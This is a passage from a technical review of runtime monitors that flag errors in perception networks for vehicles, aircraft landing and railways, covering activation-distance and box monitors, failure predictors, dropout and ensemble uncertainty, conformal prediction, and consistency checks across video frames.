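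Each hidden layer turns the image into a list of activations. Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to these activations, while Torens and colleagues used it on four image properties. The developers compute the mean activations of each class's training images and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, for the variation around these means. The monitor then calculates the distance from a new input's activations to each class mean and uses the smallest.

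The covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to how much that neuron normally varies. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.2, a deviation of 1 is ordinary for the first but very unusual for the second.

This distance suits classes whose activations form a single, roughly bell-shaped cloud. If pedestrians seen from the front form one cloud and pedestrians seen from the side form another, the mean lies in the gap between them. An input whose activations match the mean then gets a distance of zero, even though no training image produced similar activations.

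A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape. It stores the activations of the training images and measures the distance from a new input's activations to, for example, the fifth closest stored example. An input in the gap would be far from all stored examples, so the monitor would reject it. However, the machine has to store many training activations and search them for every image.

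### Stored on/off patterns

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron's output is either zero (off) or positive (on). Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019) record which neurons are on for each training image and store the patterns for each class in a compact form called a binary decision diagram. In operation, the monitor compares the pattern for a new image with those stored for the class the network predicted. It counts the positions in which they differ (the Hamming distance) and rejects the prediction if even the closest stored pattern differs in too many.

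For example, suppose pedestrians in the training images produced the patterns 1101 and 1100, and a new image that the network classifies as a pedestrian produces 0101. The closest stored pattern, 1101, differs from it in one position. A monitor that requires an exact match would reject the classification, but one that allows a single difference would accept it.

With more neurons, a monitor has to accept some patterns that never appeared in training. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible on/off patterns, and a training set of 50,000 images can produce at most 50,000 of them, so many ordinary images will produce a new one. On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds, since activations of 0.01 and 50 both count as on.

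### Box abstraction

*Outside the Box*, by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, describes a monitor that uses the size of the activations. In the monitor's simplest form, the developers record the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images of a class. These limits define a box, and the monitor accepts the network's answer only if the new image's activations lie inside the box for the class the network chose. Checking *n* neurons takes at most 2*n* comparisons.

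For example, a layer with two neurons might produce the activations (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 9) for six training images of pedestrians. The smallest box around these points runs from 1 to 9 for both neurons. If the network classifies a new image with activations (8, 2) as a pedestrian, the monitor accepts it because both values are within their limits. But the point is in an empty corner of the box, 6 units from the nearest training image. No training pedestrian combined a high value of the first neuron with a low value of the second, and the monitor misses this because the box only stores separate limits for each neuron.

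Using several smaller boxes reduces the problem. The developers sort the training activations into clusters, here the three low points and the three high ones, and draw a box around each. One box runs from 1 to 2 for both neurons and the other from 8 to 9. The point (8, 2) is outside both, so the monitor rejects it. The accepted area falls from 64 square units to 2. With ten neurons in the same arrangement, the two small boxes would fill only about two billionths of the large one, so almost everything a single box accepts could be unlike any training image.

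Smaller boxes can also raise the false alarm rate. A correctly classified pedestrian with activations (5, 5) would fall inside the large box but outside both small ones. If every training image had its own box, the monitor would reject every input whose activations did not exactly match those of a training image.

The network's errors on its own training images cause another problem. Suppose the network misclassifies one more training pedestrian, whose activations are (20, 1). If the developers include this image, the large box stretches to 20 along the first neuron and its area grows from 64 to 152. A box depends only on its extreme points, so a single outlier can more than double the region the monitor accepts.

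Guérin and colleagues built single-box monitors with and without the training images that the network had misclassified, and compared them in 54 combinations of network and test data. One of the networks had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving the misclassified images out raised the average detection rate from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision, the share of rejected answers that were actually wrong, averaged 0.68 either way, although a paired statistical test found a slight decline. The gain is small, but this step takes almost no extra work because the developers already know the correct answers for the training images.

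### Predictors trained on past errors

The distance, pattern and box monitors learn what normal activations look like. A failure predictor also learns from the network's errors. Developers run the network on labelled images, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark from the activations, the output or the image itself. Roboticists often call this introspection. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, uses the word more broadly to mean any detection of perception errors during operation.

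A predictor can also estimate a quantity instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a method by Corbière and colleagues that estimates the softmax value of the true class. If the network gives 0.6 to "cone" and 0.3 to "pedestrian" for an image of a pedestrian, the maximum softmax probability is 0.6, but the true class's value is 0.3. The lower value is a better warning, but computing it requires the correct label, so a second network learns to estimate it from the first network's features.

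Another predictor in their review estimates whether an object detector's accuracy on the current image is acceptable. It summarises the activation maps from the detector's main feature-extracting layers by their means, maxima and standard deviations, and passes these numbers to a small network. A later version uses several successive images instead of one.

Failure predictors can recognise errors on ordinary inputs, which distance monitors tend to miss, but they depend on the errors developers have collected. A good network makes few errors on its training set. The 127 misclassified images in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues would be a small sample for learning all the ways the network can fail. Developers can collect more errors from labelled images the network was not trained on, but if these contain no snow, the predictor has no examples of how the network fails in snow. Retraining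 the network also changes which inputs it gets wrong, so developers have to collect its errors again.

Yatbaz and colleagues describe one way to reduce the labelling. The developers first train the predictor on a public driving dataset, then adjust only its last two layers on a smaller labelled set from the place where the vehicle will operate. This makes the predictor easier to adapt, but it still has few training examples of errors that are rare in the smaller set.

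### Missed objects leave nothing to score

A classifier gives one answer for every image, which a monitor can score. An object detector gives a list of any number of boxes, including none. A monitor can score each box and reject false detections, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box for that person and therefore no softmax value or set of activations for the monitor to check.

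The box-abstraction monitor that Dario and colleagues built for runway detection has this limitation. Its perception network is YOLOv5-n, a small version of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass. For each runway that the network correctly detects in a training image, the developers take the values from the last layer before the output. They then build boxes around clusters of these values. In operation, the monitor can check the same layer's values for any runway that the network reports.

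YOLO discards candidate objects with a confidence below a threshold, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.695. If the true runway has a confidence of 0.69, the network discards it and the monitor has nothing to check. During a landing, an empty list is a warning because the operational design domain requires a fully visible runway, but on a street, an empty list of pedestrians is normal and doesn't reveal that the network missed someone. Lowering the threshold would recover some missed objects but would also admit more false detections.

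A box can also have the right label but be in the wrong place, and the class score does not measure how well the box fits. MetaDetect, another method in the review by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses the detector's output to estimate how much each box overlaps with the true object. This helps with badly placed boxes but not with objects that have no box.

To catch missed objects, a monitor has to examine the whole image or the activations for all of it. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a predictor that looks for missed traffic signs in the detector's activation maps, and another that maps regions where fog or glare may be hiding objects. A third looks for missed objects using only the camera image, so it can work with any detector. However, it needs examples of missed objects for training and does nearly the same job as a second object detector.

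### Predicting missed people with YOLOv8

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. They used photographs of people from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. An image counted as unsafe if it contained at least one person whom YOLOv8 did not detect with a confidence of at least 0.5 and a sufficiently accurate box.

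The monitor takes YOLOv8's activations at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects. It also runs the image through DINO, a large pretrained vision model, to get an embedding. A small trainable network turns each of these into a list of 64 numbers, and the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. Training pushes the similarity up when YOLOv8 has found everyone and down when it has missed someone. In operation, a low similarity triggers an alarm. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost never have a high similarity, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect strange inputs to trigger an alarm by default.

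They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the safe images in a validation set, then measured what percentage of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 found. The comparison included nearest-neighbour and ViM monitors that they adapted to YOLOv8's activations. The last column gives the average across six kinds of unfamiliar image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

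| Monitor | Ordinary COCO images | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| Failure predictor using DINO alone | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Full failure predictor | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary images, the nearest-neighbour and ViM monitors did little better than rejecting images at random, which would leave the figure at about 64.3%. Their AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.53, compared with 0.93 for the full predictor. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. When YOLOv8 misses a person in an everyday photograph, the activations are evidently not unusual enough for a distance monitor to reject the image.

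The comparison is uneven because the full predictor learned from labelled failures, while the nearest-neighbour and ViM monitors learned only from safe images. A predictor trained with the same labels but using only DINO's embeddings reached 69.1%. When Zimmermann and colleagues kept both sources of features but replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary classifier, the predictor reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on failures with both sources, and the similarity measure added less than one percentage point.

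The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. The full predictor was best on average, but only 1.4 points ahead of the nearest-neighbour monitor. The nearest-neighbour monitor beat it on handmade objects, and ViM beat it on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results. The threshold was the same for every kind of image, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar images could be well above or below 5%.

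Zimmermann and colleagues trained the predictor on images that were also used to train YOLOv8, which may make fewer or different errors on them than on new images. The predictor still worked on separate test photographs from the same collection, but a vehicle's camera would produce different scenes. Running DINO as well as YOLOv8 adds considerable computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames, which would leave the frames in between unmonitored. The alarm applies to the whole image, so it does not show where the missed person is.

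### Checking for runway features inside a network

Activation monitors generally flag an unusual combination of numbers without showing which part of the scene is responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a network's internal values contain the features its predictions depend on. The network locates the four corners of a runway, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. On a typical landing approach, an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

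The network divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring directions, or features, in these lists, and they approximated each list as a weighted sum of only eight features. Some of the patches that most strongly activated selected features showed runway markings, the edges of the tarmac or the horizon, while others showed textures typical of one image source.

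The images came from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. A feature that appears about equally often in all four sources probably reflects the runway scene, while one concentrated in a single source probably reflects that source's visual style. For each feature, Valentin and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its frequency across the sources by its mean frequency. They labelled the half with the lowest values "content" and the rest "style". About 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation was on content features. However, a version of the network trained from scratch had a similar share, 80%, but a much larger median error of 3.2 pixels. The share therefore does not indicate how accurate a network is.

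The monitor combines the features with logistic regression. Let *a*_j be 1 if feature *j* is active in the parts of the image that the network uses to locate the corners, and 0 otherwise. The probability that the necessary features are present is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_j β_j a_j))), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

With no active features, *p* is at most 0.5, and each active feature can only raise it, so the monitor accepts an image only on positive evidence. Fitting also favours few features, which makes the result easier to inspect. The version that Valentin and colleagues highlight used about 34 of the 512 features and reached an AUROC of 0.96. Of the features it used, 78% were content features, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

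The test was easier than this figure suggests. The monitor had to accept crops that contained the runway and reject crops of the same scenes with all four corners outside the frame. The result shows that it can detect whether the target runway is in view, but not whether it can detect a corner misplaced by ten pixels on a visible runway, which is the more likely error once an earlier stage has found the runway. Valentin and colleagues also learned the 512 features from the test images, although they held back 30% of the crops when fitting the logistic regression.

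Valentin and colleagues call an input without the necessary features "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues use the same term for any input that the network gets wrong. An input can meet only the second definition, since the network may misplace a corner even when all the features are present. The labels also depend on which image sources are used. If all four sources showed only clear skies, a feature that responds to clear sky would be labelled as content, and the monitor could count it as evidence of a runway.

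### Choosing a layer

How well an activation monitor works depends on which layers it reads. Early layers retain details of the raw image, such as noise and texture. Later layers reflect the network's interpretation of the image, but may have lost details that would reveal an unfamiliar object. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer and method varied across datasets and that researchers had no agreed guidelines for choosing them.

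Differences in layer choice also make published results hard to compare. Guérin and colleagues used the last layer before classification, Dario and colleagues the last layer before the detector's output, and Zimmermann and colleagues three intermediate scales. One monitor may do better than another because of the layer it reads rather than its method. Developers who try many layers and report only the one that does best on their test data will also overstate how well the monitor will perform on new data.

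Some monitors use several layers so that they don't depend on the choice of a single layer. Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances for both early and late layers. Dissector, by Wang and colleagues, checks whether successive layers support the same answer. FACER, by Schorn and Gauerhof, adds up the values in each activation map and combines the totals from several layers.

A monitor that reads more layers has more data to process. The activations that Zimmermann and colleagues took from YOLOv8 at three scales contain about 2.7 million values per image, more than twice as many as the 640 by 640 pixel colour image. Their nearest-neighbour monitor reduces the data by pooling each activation map over all positions, which leaves only 1,280 values if each map becomes one number. But pooling discards most of the information about location. On the finest scale, a distant pedestrian who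 covers 4 of the 6,400 positions accounts for less than 0.1% of the positions averaged, so the monitor can easily overlook a person the detector has missed.

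## Estimating uncertainty and declining to answer

A perception network's answer can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because its training was limited (epistemic or model uncertainty). For example, a distant pedestrian may cover so few pixels that even a person could not tell the figure from a signpost, and extra training would not settle what it is. An overturned truck may fill half the image and still be hard to identify for a network that was not trained on any, but adding images of overturned trucks to the training data would help.

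A single softmax output does not separate the two. Developers can learn more by running slightly different versions of the network on the same image and checking whether their outputs agree.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at every step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally stop doing this once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. A monitor can use their method as follows:

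1. Run the same image through the network *T* times, switching off a new random set of neurons each time.
2. Average the *T* outputs and take the class with the highest average as the answer.
3. Measure how much the *T* outputs differ, for example by their variance.
4. Reject the answer if this measure exceeds a threshold, which developers can choose on images kept out of training.

The mathematical justification is that these repeated passes approximate a Bayesian calculation, in which the weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values.

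Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to produce twelve images and ran a digit-reading network 100 times on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the outputs varied widely between passes, so a single pass could have given a very high softmax value to a digit that the next pass would score low.

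This measure's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on the network's design. Gal and Ghahramani used networks to extend a series of carbon dioxide measurements beyond the training data. The uncertainty kept growing with distance from that data in a network built with ReLU, but levelled off in one built with tanh, a function that itself levels off for large values. A threshold that suits one network may therefore never be reached in another.

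Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Running the passes in parallel avoids a longer delay if the hardware has spare capacity, but ten passes still take up to ten times as much computation as one. In the digit network, dropout acted only just before the last layer. The earlier layers produce the same output in every pass, so the computer has to repeat only the last layer. This saves computation but leaves out any uncertainty about the weights of the earlier layers.

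### Deep ensembles

An ensemble replaces the random passes with separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network trains on the whole training set but starts from different random weights and gets the images in a different order. The monitor runs all five on the same image, averages their probabilities, measures their disagreement and applies a threshold.

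Averaging the networks' predictions also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a single network of that period misclassified 22.2% of the images, an average of five misclassified 19.1%, and an average of ten 18.7%, so adding the second five helped only slightly.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Monte Carlo dropout gave some letters a nearly 100% probability of being a particular digit, while the ensemble became less certain as it gained networks. But the ensemble agreed most strongly on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training, and if all five make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. More varied sources, such as a radar or a different kind of model, are less likely to share a mistake.

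### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. If p̄_k is the average probability of class *k* over *M* networks or passes, the predictive entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k

It is 0 if the average puts all its probability on one class, and 1 bit if it divides it equally between two. Developers can also compute the entropy of each network's own output *p*_m and average the results. The difference between the two quantities measures disagreement:

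H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The average entropy estimates uncertainty from ambiguous data, and the disagreement estimates uncertainty from limited training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by using Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate how far each network's prediction is from the average prediction, then adding up the results. Dividing their sum by *M* gives the last term above.

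Suppose four networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian and not a signpost:

| Four estimates | Average estimate | Predictive entropy | Average entropy (data) | Disagreement (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

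The second and third rows have the same average, but the networks contradict one another only in the third. Developers choosing images to add to the training set should collect cases like the third. A monitor that has to catch errors should usually reject both, since an answer with a probability of 0.5 is as likely to be wrong as right, whatever the cause. A threshold on disagreement alone would accept the second row.

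The split is only an estimate. If all four networks gave a probability of 0.99 that an overturned truck was a building, both parts would be close to zero.

A similar split works for a quantity such as distance, if each network predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m²:

total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

For example, three networks might place a pedestrian at 38, 40 and 42 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the three means is 2.67, which gives a total variance of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. Using only one of the networks would have understated the uncertainty by almost half.

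### Perturbing the input

Developers can also keep the network fixed and change the image. The monitor makes a few slightly altered copies, for instance by brightening the image or shifting it by a few pixels. It runs the network on each copy and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

This can reveal some missed objects. If a runway falls just below the confidence threshold in Dario and colleagues' detector, it may still pass in a brightened copy of the image, and the monitor can detect the difference. The same can happen with dropout or an ensemble. In a street scene, the monitor must first match the boxes that belong to the same object across outputs.

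The alterations must not change the correct answer. Mirroring an image is harmless for a pedestrian, provided the monitor mirrors the predicted box back, but it turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. The strength of the alterations also matters, because tiny ones change almost no answers and large ones change correct answers as well as wrong ones. A network can also make the same mistake on every copy.

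ODIN, one of the output scores in the previous section, uses a perturbation differently. It computes which small change to the pixels would raise the network's softmax value, applies that change, and uses the new softmax value as its score. This requires one backward pass and a second forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | None |
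| ODIN | 2 | One backward pass |
| Four altered copies | 5 | Making the copies |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Training and storing five networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 10 | A network trained with dropout |

An ensemble of five networks has to complete fifty passes a second to process ten images a second. Developers can train one smaller network to imitate the ensemble's averaged output. This saves memory and time, but it is again unclear how far to trust a single network on unfamiliar inputs.

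Ferreira and colleagues thought that, in theory, a monitor would need only an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty. But they found that methods with provable accuracy were too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations were either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. They added that research was moving quickly and could soon change this.

### Accepting fewer inputs to make fewer errors

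Any of these measures lets a model decline to answer, which researchers call selective prediction or classification with rejection. Two numbers describe the result: the acceptance rate, which is the share of inputs the model answers, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the monitor rejects the most uncertain ones first:

| Images accepted | Errors among them | Error rate on accepted images |
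|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% |

The first 200 rejections remove 70 errors, and the next 300 remove only 20. Each further improvement requires rejecting more correct answers, because the network assigned high confidence to the remaining errors. If the uncertainty measure were useless, the error rate would stay near 10% at every acceptance rate. It can even rise, since rejecting correct answers leaves the same errors among fewer images. Some test metrics summarize the whole curve of error rate against acceptance rate in a single number.

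Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted a related curve for a mixture of digits and letters, counting every answer on a letter as wrong. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy stayed low even among high-confidence answers. The ensemble's high-confidence answers were much more accurate, so setting a high threshold helped more.

An average acceptance rate of 80% can also affect machines differently, depending on how the declined images are spread over time. If they are spread evenly, a car loses one image in five and can rely on the ones in between. If they all come from one fog bank, the car has no usable perception for minutes.

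Developers can add the reject option to a finished network, as in all the threshold methods above, or train it into the network from the start. Ferreira and colleagues cite SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, as an example of the second approach. One part of SelectiveNet classifies the image and another decides whether to accept it, and both are trained together. Developers set a target acceptance rate, and training penalises both errors on accepted images and an acceptance rate below the target. Training can then fit the network to the images it will accept rather than those it will reject.

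However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that any change to a built-in monitor means retraining the whole model, and that developers now often start from a published network they would rather not retrain. The group also prefers to have safety specialists build the monitor separately, since people with different expertise are less likely to repeat the model developers' mistakes. These objections matter a lot for a vehicle, because the acceptable rate of false alarms often becomes clear only in road tests, and engineers can adjust a separate detector's threshold without changing the network.

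### Split conformal prediction

None of the thresholds described so far guarantees an error rate. Split conformal prediction does, by measuring a trained network's errors on a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set. The method leaves the network's accuracy unchanged but replaces its single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate.

The developers first choose a nonconformity score, which measures how far a prediction is from the truth. For a distance estimate, this could be the size of the error in metres. They compute the score for each of the *n* calibration images and sort the results. For an error level α, the cut-off *q* is the score in position

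⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and an error level of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3 metres, the system reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 3 metres.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of these places, the score is no larger than *q*, so the range contains the true distance. The probability that the range contains the true distance is therefore at least 90%, even for a bad network, though its range will be wider.

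Small error levels require many calibration images. With eight images and an error level of 10%, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. The minimum is nine images for 10%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the softmax value of the true class. If *q* is 0.75, the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.25. An image with 0.6 for "cone" and 0.3 for "pedestrian" then gets both labels, and the car can brake to be safe. A monitor could also reject any image whose set contains more than one class. However, the 90% applies to all images together, not to the accepted ones alone. If the set is wrong for 10 of 100 images and the monitor rejects 20 others, the sets are right for only 70 of the 80 accepted images, or 87.5%.

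### Margins around railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied this to boxes around railway signals. They took 3,414 images from videos filmed from the driver's position on 41 French railway journeys, and tested three detectors at an error level of 10%.

Each of a box's four sides has its own error. One way to cover the whole box is to divide the error level by four and calibrate each side separately. With 99 calibration boxes, this would mean using the 98th smallest error for each side. This method is usually more cautious than necessary. Andéol and colleagues instead took the largest of the four errors for each box and calibrated that. Both methods give a margin around the box, which can be a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of the box's size.

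The enlarged boxes contained between 92% and 100% of the signals, and their sides were on average 1.33 to 1.96 times as long as before. But these figures cover only signals the detector had already found. Among the detectors, YOLOv5 had the smallest margins, partly because it reported few boxes.

Andéol and colleagues therefore also tried guarantees for whole images, which count missed signals. They used conformal risk control, a generalisation that limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of signals left uncovered. With fixed margins, the sides of the boxes had to grow by these factors:

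| What the boxes must cover | DiffusionDet | DETR, retrained on signals | YOLOv5, retrained on signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of the signals, in 90% of images | 9.83 | 7.74 | 25.96 |
| 90% of the signals, on average over images | 3.22 | 3.36 | 13.06 |
| 90% of the signals' area, on average | 1.56 | 2.16 | 12.25 |

Enlarged by a factor of 26, a box 50 pixels wide would be wider than the 1,280-pixel image. Without retraining on signals, YOLOv5 and DETR could not meet any of the three targets, because enlarging boxes does not help in an image where the detector has reported none. When a detector misses objects, conformal prediction therefore produces huge boxes or fails to calibrate, which at least exposes a weak detector before anyone relies on it. Andéol and colleagues thought conformal prediction alone was unlikely to reach low enough risk levels.

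*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by extending the guarantee to two successive steps, each with its own setting. Detection involves successive steps because a detector has to choose which candidate boxes to report before their sizes can be corrected.

### Margins around runways

In a camera-based landing system, one network draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. A second network then locates the runway's corners, so the crop must include every corner. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of YOLO on the public runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used.

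Both networks scored highly on average precision, the usual measure, at 96.9% and 98.1%. A box that cuts off the runway's edge still counts as correct under this measure if it overlaps the runway well. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Adding conformal margins, which averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, raised these stricter scores to between 53% and 57% and lowered the usual scores by one to four percentage points.

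These results are for an error level of 30%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, slightly more than the guaranteed 70%, but about a quarter still cut part of it off. Developers can choose a lower error level, but this makes the boxes larger. The runway then covers fewer pixels in the crop given to the second network, which locates the corners less precisely.

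A fixed margin is the same in fog as in sunshine, and a proportional one depends only on the size of the box. Neither indicates whether an image is worse than usual, so these margins do not replace a detector that raises an alarm. Zouzou and colleagues suggest combining conformal prediction with an ensemble or a Bayesian model. For example, the score could be the error divided by the ensemble's standard deviation. The margin would then grow when the networks disagree, and the monitor could reject images whose margin is too large.

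### Averages and changing conditions

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all conditions. If nine tenths of the images come from daytime and the system covers 95% of those, it can cover as few as 45% of the night images and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately for day and night solves this case, but it requires enough labelled images for each condition, and someone has to identify each condition beforehand.

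The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a system calibrated on an unusually easy set may have margins that are too small. With 99 calibration images, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

Above all, the images in operation must be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that all their possible orderings are equally probable, so nothing about the sequence distinguishes new images from old ones. Video from a moving vehicle easily violates this condition, often for the images on which a monitor matters most. If all 99 calibration images come from one sunny journey, the guarantee covers another image from that journey, but not one from a rainy journey the next day.

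Researchers have tried to keep the guarantee when conditions change by using networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes slightly (Massena et al., 2025, cited in Zouzou et al.). Developers can calculate how much a disturbance of a given size could raise the nonconformity score, and enlarge the prediction sets accordingly. The guarantee then holds even under deliberate manipulation, as long as the disturbance is no larger than assumed. But thick fog or an unfamiliar airport changes the image far more than such a limit usually allows.

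Another option is to give some calibration images more weight. If fog appears in 1% of the calibration images but 20% of the images in operation, the foggy calibration images can be weighted more heavily to match. This requires a good estimate of the proportions in operation, and it cannot help with kinds of scene that are missing from the calibration set.

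## Comparing outputs over time and across sensors

A monitor can test a network's outputs without knowing the right answer by checking them against facts that hold in any conditions. For example, a pedestrian does not vanish for a tenth of a second, a parked car does not turn into a bicycle, and two sensors that cover the same stretch of road should detect the same obstacles. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, no longer holds when the road stops resembling the calibration images.

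In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote these tests as ordinary program code. A model assertion is a function that takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns 0 if it finds nothing wrong, or a higher number for a more serious inconsistency. They applied three assertions to a network that finds vehicles in night-time street video. The assertions check for vehicles that disappear briefly, vehicles that appear briefly, and three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

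They then checked 50 randomly chosen alarms for each assertion by hand. The network was wrong in 96% of the alarms about brief disappearances, 88% of those about brief appearances and all of those about overlapping boxes. In the remaining cases, the software had failed to match the boxes of one vehicle from frame to frame. Some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them. They did not count errors that triggered no assertion, so the detection rate is unknown.

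### A pedestrian who disappears for one frame

To apply such a rule, the monitor first has to link the boxes that belong to the same object, for example by matching each box to the one it overlaps most in the previous frame. The default rule of Kang and colleagues then allows an object at most one change, from present to absent or back, within a window of *T* seconds. Suppose *T* is 0.5 seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The table shows whether the network reports a pedestrian in five successive frames:

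| What happens | 0.0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | Changes | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses the pedestrian once | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 2 | Correct, at 0.3 s |
| A roadside pole hides the pedestrian for one frame | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 2 | False, at 0.3 s |
| The pedestrian leaves the camera's view | yes | yes | no | no | no | 1 | None, correctly |
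| The network loses the pedestrian for good | yes | yes | no | no | no | 1 | None, a missed error |

The first two rows are identical, so no rule that uses only these outputs can distinguish a missed pedestrian from a hidden one. An engineer could exempt gaps during which a nearer object covered the pedestrian's position. The monitor would then need data about the pole, which a network trained to find road users does not provide.

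The last two rows are also identical, and here the rule makes the more dangerous kind of error. The rule also raises its alarm only at 0.3 seconds, when the network has already detected the pedestrian again. Such an alarm is therefore more useful as a sign that the network is performing poorly on the scene than as a warning about the missed frame.

The camera's frame rate also has to be high enough. Kang and colleagues did not use this rule on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, because its labelled frames are half a second apart.

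The same records can reveal when an object's predicted class keeps changing. Kang and colleagues note that similar errors contributed to a fatal crash of an automated vehicle.

Another rule limits how far an object can move between images. At ten images a second, a person sprinting at 10 m/s covers 1 metre from one image to the next, so a jump of 3 metres is impossible. The limit must also allow for errors in the position estimates. If each distance estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, two successive estimates for a person standing still will differ by more than 1 metre about 48% of the time.

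None of these rules can catch a pedestrian whom the network never detects. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looks for such misses with a failure predictor that reads a lidar network's activations over a short sequence of frames. On nuScenes, using sequences instead of single frames raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. At a 95% detection rate, the false alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%, which would still leave a car with few usable frames.

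### Implausible sizes and positions

A single frame can also contradict itself. On a flat road, a level camera at height *c* sees the feet of a person at distance *Z* at *fc*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A person of height *H* is *fH*/*Z* pixels tall in the image. Dividing one by the other removes the distance and the focal length:

box height / distance of the box's base below the horizon = H / c

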